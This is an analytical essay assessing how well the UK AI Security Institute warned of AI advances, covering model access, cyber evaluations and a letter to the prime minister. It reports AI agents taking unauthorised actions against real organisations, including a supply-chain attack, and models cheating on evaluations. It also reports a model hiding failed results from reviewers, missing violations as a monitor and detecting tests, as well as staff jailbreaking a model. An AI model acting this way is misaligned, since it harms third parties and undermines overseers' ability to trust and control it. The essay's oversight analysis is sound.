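Three questions help in judging the institute's record: whether it learned of an advance before the advance mattered, whom it told, and what those people did. Neither ministers nor the institute adopted this test. The third question goes beyond the mission statement, which covers only surprise, but it matters because a warning that nobody uses isn't worth much.

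### Access to the models

The institute can't examine a model that its developer withholds. Access has always been voluntary, and it was patchy at first. In February 2024 the institute announced that pre-release testing was under way, but journalists reported that year that three of the four major developers had not given it the pre-release access it had requested. The two accounts are compatible, because testing can begin with a single willing company.

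Cooperation had improved by the end of that year. The 16 models that Ilott and Leung counted for the first year include some that were already public, so the count is weak evidence of early access. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* provides better evidence. It lists pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both run jointly with the institute's American counterpart. The institute published these evaluations in November and December 2024, after the models had come out, so the early warning went to the developers and the two governments.

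In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had access to both Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models, before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the American government could quickly cut off foreigners' access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that four days before the minister spoke, the US commerce secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic suspended the models for all customers to avoid breaking the order. The American government later lifted the restrictions.

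Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, according to a Financial Times report cited by Kelly (2026) in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, adds that the company had never bypassed the institute before and had designed the model for cyber security and the life sciences. Those are two of the fields in which the institute most wants early warning.

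Anthropic had not given the institute access to the model. It explained that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report at Prime Minister's Questions. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story.

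Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, "because they're American companies". British officials had already worried that the US government would become the only one reviewing frontier AI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

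Narayan announced on 12 October, when Mythos 5.1 had been in use for almost six weeks, that the institute would keep its pre-release access after all. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Narayan was "very confident" about testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last. The minister said that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

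### Claude Mythos

The institute's best example is the first Claude Mythos model, from April 2026. Anthropic announced it but didn't release it to the public, fearing it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The New York Times.

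The AI Security Institute tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, where the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text, and on simulated attacks that combine many such steps. One simulation, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. The institute found "continued improvement" on the challenges and "significant improvement" on the simulations. The improvement on the simulations is more worrying because a real attacker has to get through a whole network.

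The scores rose further in later tests. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had previously solved, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10. The institute cautioned that these results did not show how the models would perform against actively defended company systems.

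Ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) passed the warning on to business leaders in an open letter of 15 April, *AI cyber threats*. They wrote that the institute had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting, and recommended a basic security certificate and a free alert service run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Anthropic's announcement, the institute's results and the letter all came within ten days.

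I think this was a good warning but a poor example of foresight. The institute told businesses something useful while most attackers still couldn't get the model, and its independent results made it harder to dismiss Anthropic's claims as marketing. But Anthropic had given businesses that time by holding the model back. The institute measured an advance that had already happened, and Kendall and Jarvis conceded that AI's cyber capabilities were accelerating "even faster than had been previously envisaged". The model still came as a shock abroad, and Jones recalls that it led to crisis meetings among finance ministers and central bankers.

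What the recipients did is less clear. The letter only gave advice, and the government had trouble protecting its own systems. The November cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions forced services offline, though that doesn't prove the department ignored the spring warning. Narayan had set up a task force in October to protect government systems, after two pilot projects using frontier AI found more than 1,000 possible weak spots. But the prime minister ordered a rapid review of every department's cyber defences only after the attack, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

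### How fast cyber capability doubles

Mythos also did not fit the closest thing the institute has to a published forecast. The institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete on their own, measured by roughly how long a human expert would need, and estimates how many months that length takes to double.

In November 2025 the institute's estimate was 8 months. By February 2026 it had internally cut the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" both trends, and the institute wrote in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it was unclear whether a new, faster trend had begun.

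The revision makes a large difference to planning. Suppose the best models can complete tasks that take an expert one hour. If that length doubles every 8 months, as estimated in November, models will manage 8-hour tasks two years later. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as estimated in February, they will manage tasks of about 34 hours. The next two models did better than either estimate predicted.

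The pace of progress surprised the institute, but it had said that the pace was uncertain. Help Net Security quotes its statement that the evidence can't show "how the rate of progress will evolve" or when AI will reach particular thresholds. To its credit, the institute also published the earlier figure alongside the later one, so outsiders can see how far off it was.

Part of the error may come from how capabilities are measured. An AI agent usually does better with more computing power, but testers cap how much it can use on a task. The AI Security Institute later found that raising the cap changed both the difficulty of the tasks agents could solve and how fast the most advanced agents appeared to improve. A trend based on tight caps may understate what an attacker with a large budget could do.

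Kendall and Jarvis wrote to businesses in April that frontier model capabilities were doubling "every 4 months", while Narayan told Parliament in September that the length of cyber tasks had doubled every five. The institute's own estimate was 4.7 months. The April letter may have rounded this down instead of up, or the ministers may have had a newer estimate that the institute never published. The letter's wording was also too broad, because the institute had measured a narrow set of cyber tasks, not AI capability in general.

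The AI Security Institute's summer 2026 comparison of open-weight models with the leading companies' closed models is more useful for planning. Two recent open models had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If the newer gap applied to Mythos, open models with comparable skills would have appeared between August and November 2026. This is my extrapolation, not the institute's forecast, but it shows how a test of one model can give defenders a rough deadline.

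### The test that went wrong

In July 2026 a routine cyber evaluation surprised the institute. AI agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including an attack on a software project. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs between 25 and 28 July. The institute identified no real-world harm.

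The institute already had reasons to be careful. In March it had introduced a benchmark for whether agents can break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator. On 21 July, four days before the runs began, it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

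None of this research predicted the particular attack, and the agents did not need to break out, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access. Still, the institute had been collecting evidence that agents might not stay within the limits their testers intended, and its precautions had not kept up with that evidence. Narayan told Parliament that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented this and similar incidents at AI companies.

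The institute handled the aftermath better. It stopped the relevant work, investigated and published an incident report. It then restricted internet access and began adding real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes. In October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which examines why Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on.

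The institute also based a new test on the accident. On 28 September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute may have told OpenAI privately before then, but customers had been using the model for more than three weeks before they could read about this tendency.

### The letter to the prime minister

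On 29 November 2026 the institute gave its broadest warning so far, about the growing use of AI to build new AI. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

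Their central claim was that, on the current course, AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain". They were firmer about current safety techniques, writing that there was "no reliable evidence" that these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes some of the evidence. Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In its own tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the institute found that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When the model reviewed transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In 85% of runs, the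 model suspected that it was being tested. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so the last figure casts doubt on reassuring results in general.

This warning looks more like foresight than the Mythos evaluation does, because it concerned something that had not fully happened. The institute had also been following the subject since at least 2024, when it paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about how soon AI might automate their work. But the 26% figure came from Anthropic, so the warning relied partly on what a developer had chosen to disclose.

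The passages of the letter that Reuters and Faisal quote give no probability or date, and "could advance faster" is compatible with almost any outcome, so it is hard to judge whether the warning was accurate. The stated uncertainty is still useful to a minister, who might otherwise take the warning as a firm prediction.

Burnham had the letter published the next day and quoted its conclusion to a parliamentary committee. Besides the domestic measures and the four guardrails, he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. The response was fast but mostly diplomatic. The Prime Minister's Office also described frontier models as advancing "much faster than anyone expected",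 although the government had set out three years earlier to minimise surprise.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. It is unclear what part, if any, the institute played.

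By that account, Britain learned the news from Washington, not from a pre-release test. The case also suggests that a test shortly before launch may come too late, because a model can make a dangerous discovery while it is still inside the company. Weeks earlier, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed weak controls on the internal use of unreleased models among the ten gaps it identified.

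### Who hears the warnings

Developers are often the first to hear about the institute's findings. The institute's staff got past the safeguards on a new ChatGPT model in about six hours and obtained hacking tips. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix such problems and report back. Telling developers is probably the most direct way the institute's findings lead to action, but outsiders can rarely check how complete the fixes are.

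The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Withholding a working method for making a weapon is clearly better than publishing it, but because of this secrecy the public can't tell whether the institute missed an advance or foresaw it and didn't say so.

Leaving Parliament out is harder to excuse, since its committees can take evidence in private. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply. The institute then offered a date in the conference recess, when MPs would be away. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament".

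A meeting followed the complaint and may have resulted from it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists de Zoete as a witness on 13 October, and the committee confirmed the next day that the institute had appeared. MPs had waited about three months, during a period when, by the institute's estimate, the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling in less than five months.
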